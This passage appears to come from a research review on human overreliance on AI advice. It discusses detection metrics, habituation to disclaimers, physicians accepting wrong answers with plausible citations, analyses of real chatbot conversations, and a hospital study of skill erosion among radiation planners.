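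None of these methods scored above 0.50 on F1, a measure of how well a method detects its target, where 1 is perfect. A method would score 0.50 if, for example, half of the moments it flagged were moments of high trust and it missed half of all such moments. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signals in how people behave during a chat, partly because final answers alone cannot show whether someone relied on the AI for good reasons or complied blindly.

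High trust can be justified. A person who rates their trust in an AI at 9 when it is almost never wrong has judged it well, and a counter-explanation would mostly create false doubts. A better trigger would compare the user's trust with the AI's accuracy on that kind of question, so the developer would have to know that accuracy.

### Repeated use, professionals and real products

Participants took about 15 minutes in the trust experiments on science questions and about 10 minutes when judging LSAT questions and jars. There is very little evidence about what happens over weeks. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that help people make decisions and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes with repeated use.

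They split the effect of such help into parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The *immediate effect* of help is its effect the first time someone gets it. The *habituation effect* is the difference between someone who has had it on every earlier decision and someone getting it for the first time. The same distinction applies to interventions against overreliance. The disclaimer lowered acceptance of wrong LSAT advice by 12 points in people who saw it a few times. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may stop working as users learn to ignore it. If habituation removed 9 of the 12 points, for example, only 3 would remain.

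Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, the change in how well people decide when they lose the help after getting used to it. To measure all of these effects, they propose giving some people the help throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different, randomly chosen times. Short experiments that compare one group with another cannot separate the effects.

Professionals have taken part in several experiments, but they mostly answered test questions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians judged 16 cases each, and a language model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether the sources it cited supported its answer. When at least one source did, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when none did. But physicians who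 had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when at least one source supported it, compared with 92% when none did.

Physicians were therefore more likely to accept advice, whether correct or wrong, when its sources seemed to support it. They rated the sources themselves, so some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Their expertise still did not keep them from accepting wrong answers with plausible citations.

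There is a lot of evidence from deployed products, but it leaves out the main outcome. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. When the answer contained something to check, 28.7% of users questioned or disputed it. About 32% of these answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

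Expressions of uncertainty were associated with more questioning and disputing by users, and the association was slightly stronger for questioning. Biswas and Lin could not tell whether users had opened a link or searched elsewhere. They also could not tell whether the answers were correct, so the data can't show whether users questioned wrong answers more than right ones.

The closest study of an intervention at work is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42 staff at a hospital system, including cancer specialists, for a year as they used an AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster. But a planner who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, and a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at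 planning without the AI.

When staff raised these concerns, Ehsan and colleagues added a display showing which coworkers had accepted or changed the AI's plans in earlier cases, and why. It could include facts that the AI lacked, such as a foreign patient's visa limits. Staff said it helped them stop accepting the AI's plans without question. The researchers had no comparison group and reported no error rates, and more than one plan can be right for a patient, so it is unclear whether staff rejected more bad plans or just more plans.

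One doctor had also devised a personal rule to review a case with the AI switched off after approving three in a row almost instantly. Doctors can notice a run of quick approvals as they work, without a trust rating, but nobody has tested whether using it as a trigger catches mistakes.
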